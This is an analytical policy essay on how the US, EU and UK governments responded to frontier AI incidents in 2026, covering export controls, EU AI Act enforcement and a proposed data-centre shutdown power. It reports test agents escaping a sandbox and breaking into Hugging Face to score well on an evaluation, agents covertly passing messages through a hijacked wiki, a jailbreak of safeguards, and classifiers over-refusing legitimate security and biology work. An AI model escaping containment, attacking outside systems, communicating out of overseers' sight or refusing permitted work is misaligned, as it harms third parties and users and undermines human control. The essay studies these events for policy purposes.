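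These reactions are weak evidence of actual losses. Tugendhat's claim is especially hard to assess, because researchers who relied on a three-day-old model could usually have gone back to whatever they used before. But the political damage may last longer than the disruption. If European customers move to European models, the next American order will hurt them less, and Washington will have less influence over what they can use.

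The shutdown also reduced safety in one respect, because an order meant to hinder attackers took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing members, who were supposed to use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers did. Selected American organisations got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other members, both American and foreign. These members probably kept Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given selected partners in April, since the company said the order did not affect its other models.

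The exemption of 26 June is the best sign that side effects influenced the government at all. Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 first as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and cutting off these users could hurt the public most. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce allowed the return because it had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands, and was satisfied with the safeguards. Vetted American organisations are also the users least likely to pass a model on to a foreign army, so the government would have chosen the same list for either reason.

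### Two accounts of the dispute

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials had asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks also accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

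According to the same article, the news site Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. That would explain why the government chose an export control and included a model that was never on general sale, but not why the order covered the British and the French. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee only that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

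Anthropic said that the finding was narrow and no reason to recall a commercial model. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, attackers could still get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 went offline.

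That is a strong argument, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a product to defend. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said nobody had completed one. It is unclear whether the British work influenced Washington. Even if the Amazon finding was harmless in itself, a cautious official could have taken it as a warning that worse ones would follow.

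Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it refused a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports Sacks on this point. In any case, the talks were short, because the order came only three days after the release. The government tried persuasion and then went directly to a drastic measure.

Two milder courses seem possible. Commerce could have limited the letter to the countries its own rule was written for, though Anthropic would still have had to identify those countries' citizens among its American users. Or Commerce could have set a deadline for a better safeguard. Anthropic built one in about two weeks, so a deadline of that length might have avoided the shutdown. The bypass would have remained unfixed in the meantime, and the risk to the public would have been small if Anthropic was right about the finding and large if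 the government was.

### The missing procedure

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, criticizes how the government reached its decision. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes formal licensing of AI. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, at least follows a process that Congress set up and can oversee. A vetting regime of that kind would have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. In June the government published no standard for what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged bypass from the press.

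Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar complaints in an 18 June letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first sought a voluntary fix, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Kessler told the House committee that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The diplomats who would hear the allies' complaints therefore had no formal say. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statute to govern the process and the same rules for every developer.

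The lack of procedure did not weaken the threat and may have strengthened it. When a committee member asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that the industry now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, S&P Global reports. By then OpenAI had already complied once. At the government's request, it released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners in late June, and it did not release GPT-5.6 Sol widely until 9 July. It complained that such reviews were not sustainable. Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted that OpenAI would comply, though it might have done so even if it had not seen what happened to Anthropic.

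An unpredictable power is less useful for getting companies to behave well. A company that doesn't know what triggers the order can't avoid it by improving its safeguards, and may decide that its safest course is to build good relations with the officials who sign the orders. Londoño expects this, and warns of political retaliation and favouritism.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. It stops the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. But it also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging. After Fable 5 returned, some users also complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. So some of the order's side effects continued after it ended, because the product that returned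 was more restrictive.

The company also made promises about future models. It will give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it is drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

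- how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same. An agreed score might have shortened the argument in June.

How much Anthropic conceded is unclear. It had worked with the government on testing models for nearly two years. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to share new models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licensing requirement. Anthropic's new promises go further than that invitation but are similar in kind. The government lifted the controls in return for a fix to a bypass that Anthropic considered harmless.

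### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that around 9 July the models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox and used it to escape. They worked out that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, probably held material that would help them score well on the test. They attacked it from 11 to 13 July, until Hugging Face detected and stopped them. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and announced it on 21 July.

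About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit California later filed. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' services.

Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and attacked it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. It was more serious than the June finding by almost any measure. Amazon's researchers had shown that a model could help an attacker with a task other models could also do, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken into a company unconnected to the test.

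Hugging Face found that American models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish this work from an attack. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. The stricter classifier that helped to end the dispute over Fable 5 in June may cause more refusals of this kind.

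### The federal response

On 29 July, President Trump was asked about the break-in and said that his administration was "looking at controls" but did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China", according to *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). He added, "I know many of these people", and said that he didn't want to keep them from doing great work.

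Two days later, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. On 29 September, Trump announced that he and AI company leaders had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

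Federal authorities apparently never ordered OpenAI to stop its tests or withdraw a model. OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its services. No federal rule requires developers to report incidents with models they use internally, so the company did not have to tell the federal government what had happened. Covino and colleagues think the incident also fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws in California, Illinois and New York.

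State officials went further. Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from the company. California opened its own investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate monitoring in an environment they could escape. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity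 failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. In a statement to Boone for *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

California is asking the court for:

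- an order to stop the practices that it considers unlawful
- an order to end what it calls a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole
- a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees
- the return of any money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Surrendering profits could also be expensive.

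None of this requires taking ChatGPT offline. An order about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its experiments would slow its research without affecting its customers. California has therefore asked for an intermediate measure with few side effects, but it asked four months after the attack and must persuade a judge to grant it.

### Whether June's disruption explains July's restraint

In June, Washington's order angered allies, deprived some cyber defenders of a tool and provoked a lawsuit. Four weeks after lifting it, Washington was reluctant to restrict anyone. The timing alone doesn't show that Washington had learned to fear side effects, because the two cases differed in several other ways.

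| | Fable 5, June | Hugging Face break-in, July |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened | Researchers got around a safeguard, with no reported harm | Agents broke into an outside company |
| Where the danger came from | Models that customers were using | Models in OpenAI's own tests, one of them unreleased |
| How the company had treated the government's requests | Reportedly refused to fix or withdraw the model | Had delayed a release when asked |
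| Whom an order would have hurt | Customers, foreign staff, allies and cyber defenders | Mostly OpenAI's researchers, if the order covered only the tests |
| Federal response | An order within three days of the release | A request for a briefing, then a voluntary accord |

Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off customers without making OpenAI's sandbox any safer, so fear of hurting bystanders would have been a good reason to leave it on the market. But the government could have looked for a way to stop only the dangerous tests until OpenAI had secured them. That would have affected the public very little, so a government that held back only to protect users would not have objected to it. Kessler's remarks also count against the idea that the events of June had frightened officials, because in mid-July he was still reminding companies of the tool he had used against Anthropic.

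The limits of export control law better explain why Washington responded differently to OpenAI. An export control limits who may receive a technology, and foreign access had not caused OpenAI's agents to escape. Commerce might have had a stronger legal case for barring OpenAI's foreign staff from the unreleased model than it had for barring Fable 5's users, since direct access to a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, according to *Harvard Law Review*. But barring the staff would have disrupted OpenAI's research without fixing the sandbox. The attack had also ended a week before OpenAI announced it, so an emergency order would have come too late to stop it.

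Trump's stated reason was industrial policy. That can't by itself explain why the two cases were handled differently, because Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers. The difference makes more sense if the aim both times was to stay ahead of China, since keeping an American model out of Chinese hands and letting an American company continue its research both serve that aim.

Politics may have mattered as well, because the administration was already fighting with Anthropic and had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. The day after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day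 proves" the Pentagon had been right to end its contract with Anthropic.

It is hard to separate hostility from ordinary enforcement here. Even without hostility, a government following tit for tat would have been tougher on Anthropic than on OpenAI, because Anthropic had, by Sacks's account, refused a request, while OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 when asked. But under tit for tat, the government should also respond more harshly when a company does serious damage and is slow to notice it, and Washington responded more mildly to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

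## The EU AI Office's first months with power to withdraw models

The EU has a statutory procedure for withdrawing models, whereas the US government took Fable 5 offline with a confidential letter and no published standard. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information but, as far as the public record shows, had used none of its stronger powers.

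The rules for general-purpose models took effect a year before the AI Office's powers to enforce them. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which the act calls models with systemic risk because they could do harm on a large scale, for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

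### The steps from a question to a recall

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it wants to check that a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it and to its source code | When the information is insufficient, or the act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request fixes, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | Where "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for some fixes |
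| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the developer breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, or refuses access or a requested measure |

The Commission can ask for information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

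In an evaluation, the Commission examines the model itself instead of relying on the company's description. It can appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 specialists who advise the AI Office. An evaluation takes up the company's time and requires it to reveal confidential information, but does not disrupt users.

Before demanding access or requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding against them. A binding commitment is a useful intermediate measure because the Commission can enforce it while the model stays available.

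*Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the European Commission can request. It can ask a developer to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. It can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

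The middle option, requesting a new safeguard, has the strictest condition. On paper, the Commission must evaluate a dangerous model before making that request, but the article doesn't require an evaluation before the model is taken off the market. The Commission can't use the first option instead, because it doesn't cover the safety duties in Article 55. A developer could still offer a safeguard voluntarily, and the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55. But to order a safety fix, the Commission first needs the staff and access to carry out an evaluation.

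Using withdrawal as a shortcut would be risky for the Commission. Under the principle of proportionality, EU courts generally ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive relative to the benefits. A withdrawal would probably fail this test if a filter could solve the same problem. Damage to users and dependent businesses could also count against it, so the Commission's lawyers have to consider side effects even if the commissioner isn't worried about them.

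Recital 164 of the act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that regulation, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act faster in an emergency. Article 93 sets no wind-down period and doesn't mention businesses that have built on the model. The Commission could probably use its power to "restrict" a model to let existing customers keep using it for a time while barring new ones.

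The Commission's power to recall a model under the AI Act is weaker than the word "recall" suggests, because the Commission "requests" the measure and ultimately relies on fining a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of sales. If a developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU (a hypothetical share), leaving for a year would cost it 20% of its turnover. Refusing and paying the maximum fine would cost less, even if the Commission fined it six times that year. Few large companies would openly defy the Commission, though, because customers such as banks and public bodies might drop a supplier that did.

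### What the AI Office has done since August

An informal step comes before all of these. In the year before the powers began, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Office calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and planned to continue or intensify them after 2 August. It may use its formal powers where the talks "are not sufficient".

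The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision before that as "very cooperative".

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week without naming the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

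Virkkunen said not every developer received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news service Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies outside these informal talks. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

In September the AI Office had to deal with a stranger incident. That spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

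Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company made it public.

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. The code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and apparently did no measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline, if either, applied. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about what they will change.

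On 11 September he went further, saying it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though nobody has described these tests as an evaluation under Article 92.

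The next requests did name companies. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. These included the Hugging Face break-in in July and a case in which an Anthropic model under test had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had volunteered some documents before October, but the AI Office found these inadequate, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

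According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

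| Formal step | Known uses from 2 August to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Two rounds: in August, more than 30 companies about copyright and an undisclosed number about safety and security; in October, OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
| Evaluations | None |
| Structured dialogues | None |
| Binding commitments | None |
| Requests for fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
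| Fines | None |

The Commission may have opened a structured dialogue with some other developer without announcing it. It would be harder to hide a withdrawal.

### Why the Commission has withdrawn no model

The powers were four months old in December, and the Commission rarely finishes a case that quickly. Christoph cites its record under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Its investigation of Grok, which began in January 2026, was still undecided in December. The spokesperson's statement that officials were still reading the replies also suggests that they needed more time.

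The law may also not cover the incidents. According to The Next Web, Article 55's duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model it had never released. The act also exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

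If they are right, the Commission might have grounds for a fine or for demanding changes to how a company tests its models. But it would have little reason to order a withdrawal, because that would not repair OpenAI's sandbox. Officials have not publicly conceded any gap in the law. When a journalist asked whether the act was up to the task, Regnier replied that it was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper".

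Staffing is another constraint. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If all 72 only read the replies of 30 companies, each company would have fewer than three readers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which is close to an official admission that it has too few people. A shortage like this mostly delays evaluations, because gathering evidence that would survive in court takes many more people than writing a withdrawal order.

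American trade pressure could discourage every kind of enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". No official has cited this pressure as a reason for leniency toward AI developers. The fine also shows that the Commission was willing to anger Washington, at least in a case it had spent longer preparing. The pressure may have eased since then. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened Trump.

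Officials have apparently never said that they are holding back because a withdrawal would harm European users. Regnier's phrase "extreme cases" more naturally refers to the danger from the model, though it could refer to the damage a withdrawal would cause. His criticism of Washington's order against Fable 5 in June was about discrimination against partners, not disruption.

Fear of disrupting users explains the Commission's record poorly. A regulator that worried only about users would avoid withdrawals and rely on measures that leave the service running. The Commission could evaluate a model, make a company's promises binding or fine it for a late report without cutting off any customers, but it has announced none of these. Something else must be slowing it down, and the newness of the powers, the legal doubts and the staff shortage all apply to mild measures too. Side effects might become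 the main obstacle later, if an investigation shows that a widely used model is dangerous and its developer refuses to fix it.

### Models that reach Europe late or not at all

Strict regulation can limit users' access to AI models even if nobody orders a withdrawal, because companies may hold products back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

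Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The biggest barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The EU and the UK have similar laws on this, so the study suggests that the gap between them arose because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

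Most of these delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, while it ranked as the most capable model. But Anthropic gave European developers access through its API on the same day as American developers.

These numbers are a poor guide to how much harm a withdrawal would do. People waiting for a new model can keep using what they have, but a withdrawal takes away a model they may have built their work around. The study also counts late releases without measuring how much harm the delays did.

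The study is weak evidence about the AI Act in particular, because its data end before the Commission could enforce the act. The researchers found no strong sign that the act had caused delays. They cautioned that enforcement could create barriers in future (Figueiredo, 2026). One of them, John Lidiard, said policymakers should consider delays when they design and implement AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

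Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. One possible reason is that regulators had clarified the rules. If so, the AI Office could reduce the side effects of its powers by explaining early what would lead it to restrict a model. This would also make it easier for companies to act on the threat. According to the study, which cites the order against Fable 5, American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

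### A working ladder or a place to stop

The first four months fit the theory of responsive regulation quite well. The AI Office began with talks. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered proved insufficient, it used its power to demand more, and it is now reportedly preparing investigations. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, so a lack of withdrawals doesn't mean the Office has failed. Regnier's mention of recalls may have made the companies more forthcoming, though there is no public evidence that either changed its behaviour because of it.

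A less generous reading is that the AI Office finds it comfortable to keep asking questions. Baldwin and Black warned that regulators often fail to escalate to tougher measures. Each request for information gives officials something to announce while they put off a harder decision. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and the Commission was still assessing the replies about it in December. Its August requests went mainly to companies it was not already talking to. That rewards cooperation, as tit for tat recommends, but it also lets a company avoid formal questions for a while by staying in friendly contact.

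Outside groups have been pressing the Commission to use stronger enforcement measures. In November several organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that signed a similar appeal in July, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

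The evidence so far slightly favours the first reading, because the AI Office moved from voluntary documents to compulsory requests when it was dissatisfied, though this was the smallest step available. An evaluation or a binding commitment would be much better evidence that it is willing to use stronger powers, and neither would deprive anyone of a model. A third round of questions about the same incidents would support the critics. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission is due to decide on the investigations shortly before Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027.

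## Britain's rejected power to shut down data centres

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting a minister shut down data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and most other online services, if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. Britain's government rejected this power, which was more drastic than the EU's unused power to withdraw AI models.

Sobel proposed this as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals, electricity and drinking water. The bill also brings large data centres under those rules.

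### The emergency Sobel had in mind

Eleven other MPs sponsored the text, which appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Most were Labour, and two were Conservative. The amendment would have let the government create the power later, through regulations, and give it to the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible.

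The minister could then have ordered the shutdown of a whole data centre or of an AI system running in one. This would have required reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused, or contributed to, a breach or breakdown of the computer systems behind essential services. It would not have mattered whether the AI acted on its own or a person directed it. The breach also had to pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of one of these:

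- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The regulations would have required data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, setting up secure channels for receiving the minister's order, and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failure to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence.

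The minister would have had to give Parliament the reasons for an order within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel also told the Commons that any operator who received an order could go straight to the High Court, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. But the proposed text allowed that court challenge only under a separate power, which would have let the minister close premises or turn off systems if an operator was suspected of neglecting its preparations. An operator that had prepared properly and then received an emergency order would apparently have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

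Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, said the amendment included proportionality. It sets a high threshold for an emergency, but contains no explicit proportionality test, no wind-down period and no duty to find out who else depends on the building. These omissions matter because closing a large data centre could itself cause large-scale disruption to essential services, one of the catastrophes the power was meant to prevent.

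The amendment would also have covered less than some supporters thought. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation and backed the proposal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes him as saying that the power would help if someone used British data centres for cyberattacks, or if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text fits the first case but not the second. It covered an AI system only if the system had contributed to a breach and many people in Britain or providers of essential services already had access to it, so a developer could have trained a dangerous model in a British data centre without triggering the power.

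### The version in the House of Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. It appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| | Sobel's version | Clement-Jones's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems the minister could shut down | Those that a data centre runs and that many people in Britain or essential services can use | Those that many people in Britain or essential services can use |
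| AI systems that could cause an emergency | The same ones | Any that run in a data centre, as well as those in wide use |
| Who must prepare for a shutdown | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty for failing to prepare | Not stated | Two years in prison and a fine |

The most important change is that AI providers, meaning those who deploy AI systems on a large scale, would also have to have their own equipment, secure channels and drills. A minister who wanted to stop one chatbot could then order the company that runs it to do so, without cutting off the data centre's other customers.

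Clement-Jones's version also covers emergencies caused by an unreleased model, but the minister could shut down individual AI systems only if they were in wide use. If a model still in testing caused the emergency, the minister could order only the closure of the data centre, even though that would do far more collateral damage. The text also kept some of Sobel's old subsection numbers, so the references meant to set up the court challenge point to the wrong places. Such mistakes are common in early drafts and easy to correct, but they meant this draft was not ready to become law.

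### What a shutdown would interrupt

An operator can shut down a data centre by switching off the power to its servers, or by cutting their network connections, which leaves them running but unable to communicate with the outside. Either way, every customer in the building loses service unless the operator can isolate the dangerous system.

The harm from shutting down a data centre depends on who uses it. If one developer uses a whole site to train models, closing it stops the training and affects few other people. In a cloud data centre, many customers rent shares of the same machines, and software automatically moves their work between them. A shop's website, a clinic's appointment system and an AI agent may all depend on the same equipment. Sobel distinguished AI data centres from other kinds, but his amendment treated them all alike.

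At the bill's second reading in the Lords, the minister introducing it said data centres were critical to nearly all of Britain's economic activity and public services, from "NHS patient records to financial systems", according to Westminster Brief. The government had designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave their loss the same status as the loss of energy or water services, according to Westminster Brief's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations*.

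Nobody seems to have estimated what closing a large British data centre would cost, but two cyberattacks allow rough comparisons. In 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs medical tests for hospitals. Sobel told the Commons that the attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. Luke Myer, a Labour MP, said a 2020 attack on Redcar and Cleveland council left about 135,000 residents without online public services and cost more than £10 million.

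An orderly shutdown of a few days would cost less than an attack on the same systems, because attackers also damage the systems and repairs can take months. But each of these attacks hit a single organisation, and shutting down a shared data centre would affect many at once.

A cloud outage is closer to a shutdown, because the data usually survives. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day, including those of British banks. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, raised the outage in the Commons debate on the bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records her saying that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She had been asking for seven years how much the government depends on the two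 companies and had learned that nobody in government keeps track. A minister who had to decide quickly whether to close one of their data centres might not know which public services would fail.

A shutdown could also disable defences. An organisation may keep its backups in the data centre or run its intrusion-detection software there. Hugging Face, for example, would have lost the AI model it used to analyse July's break-in if a government had closed the data centre where that model ran.

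Closing a data centre might not stop the dangerous AI. Large online services spread their work over several sites so that they can survive the loss of one. For example, if a model runs at five sites, each at 70% of capacity, and the government closes one, the other four can carry all the work at 87.5% of capacity, and users may notice nothing. If the government closes a second site, the remaining three can handle only about six-sevenths of the work. In either case, a clinic that keeps its records only at the first site loses access to them all.

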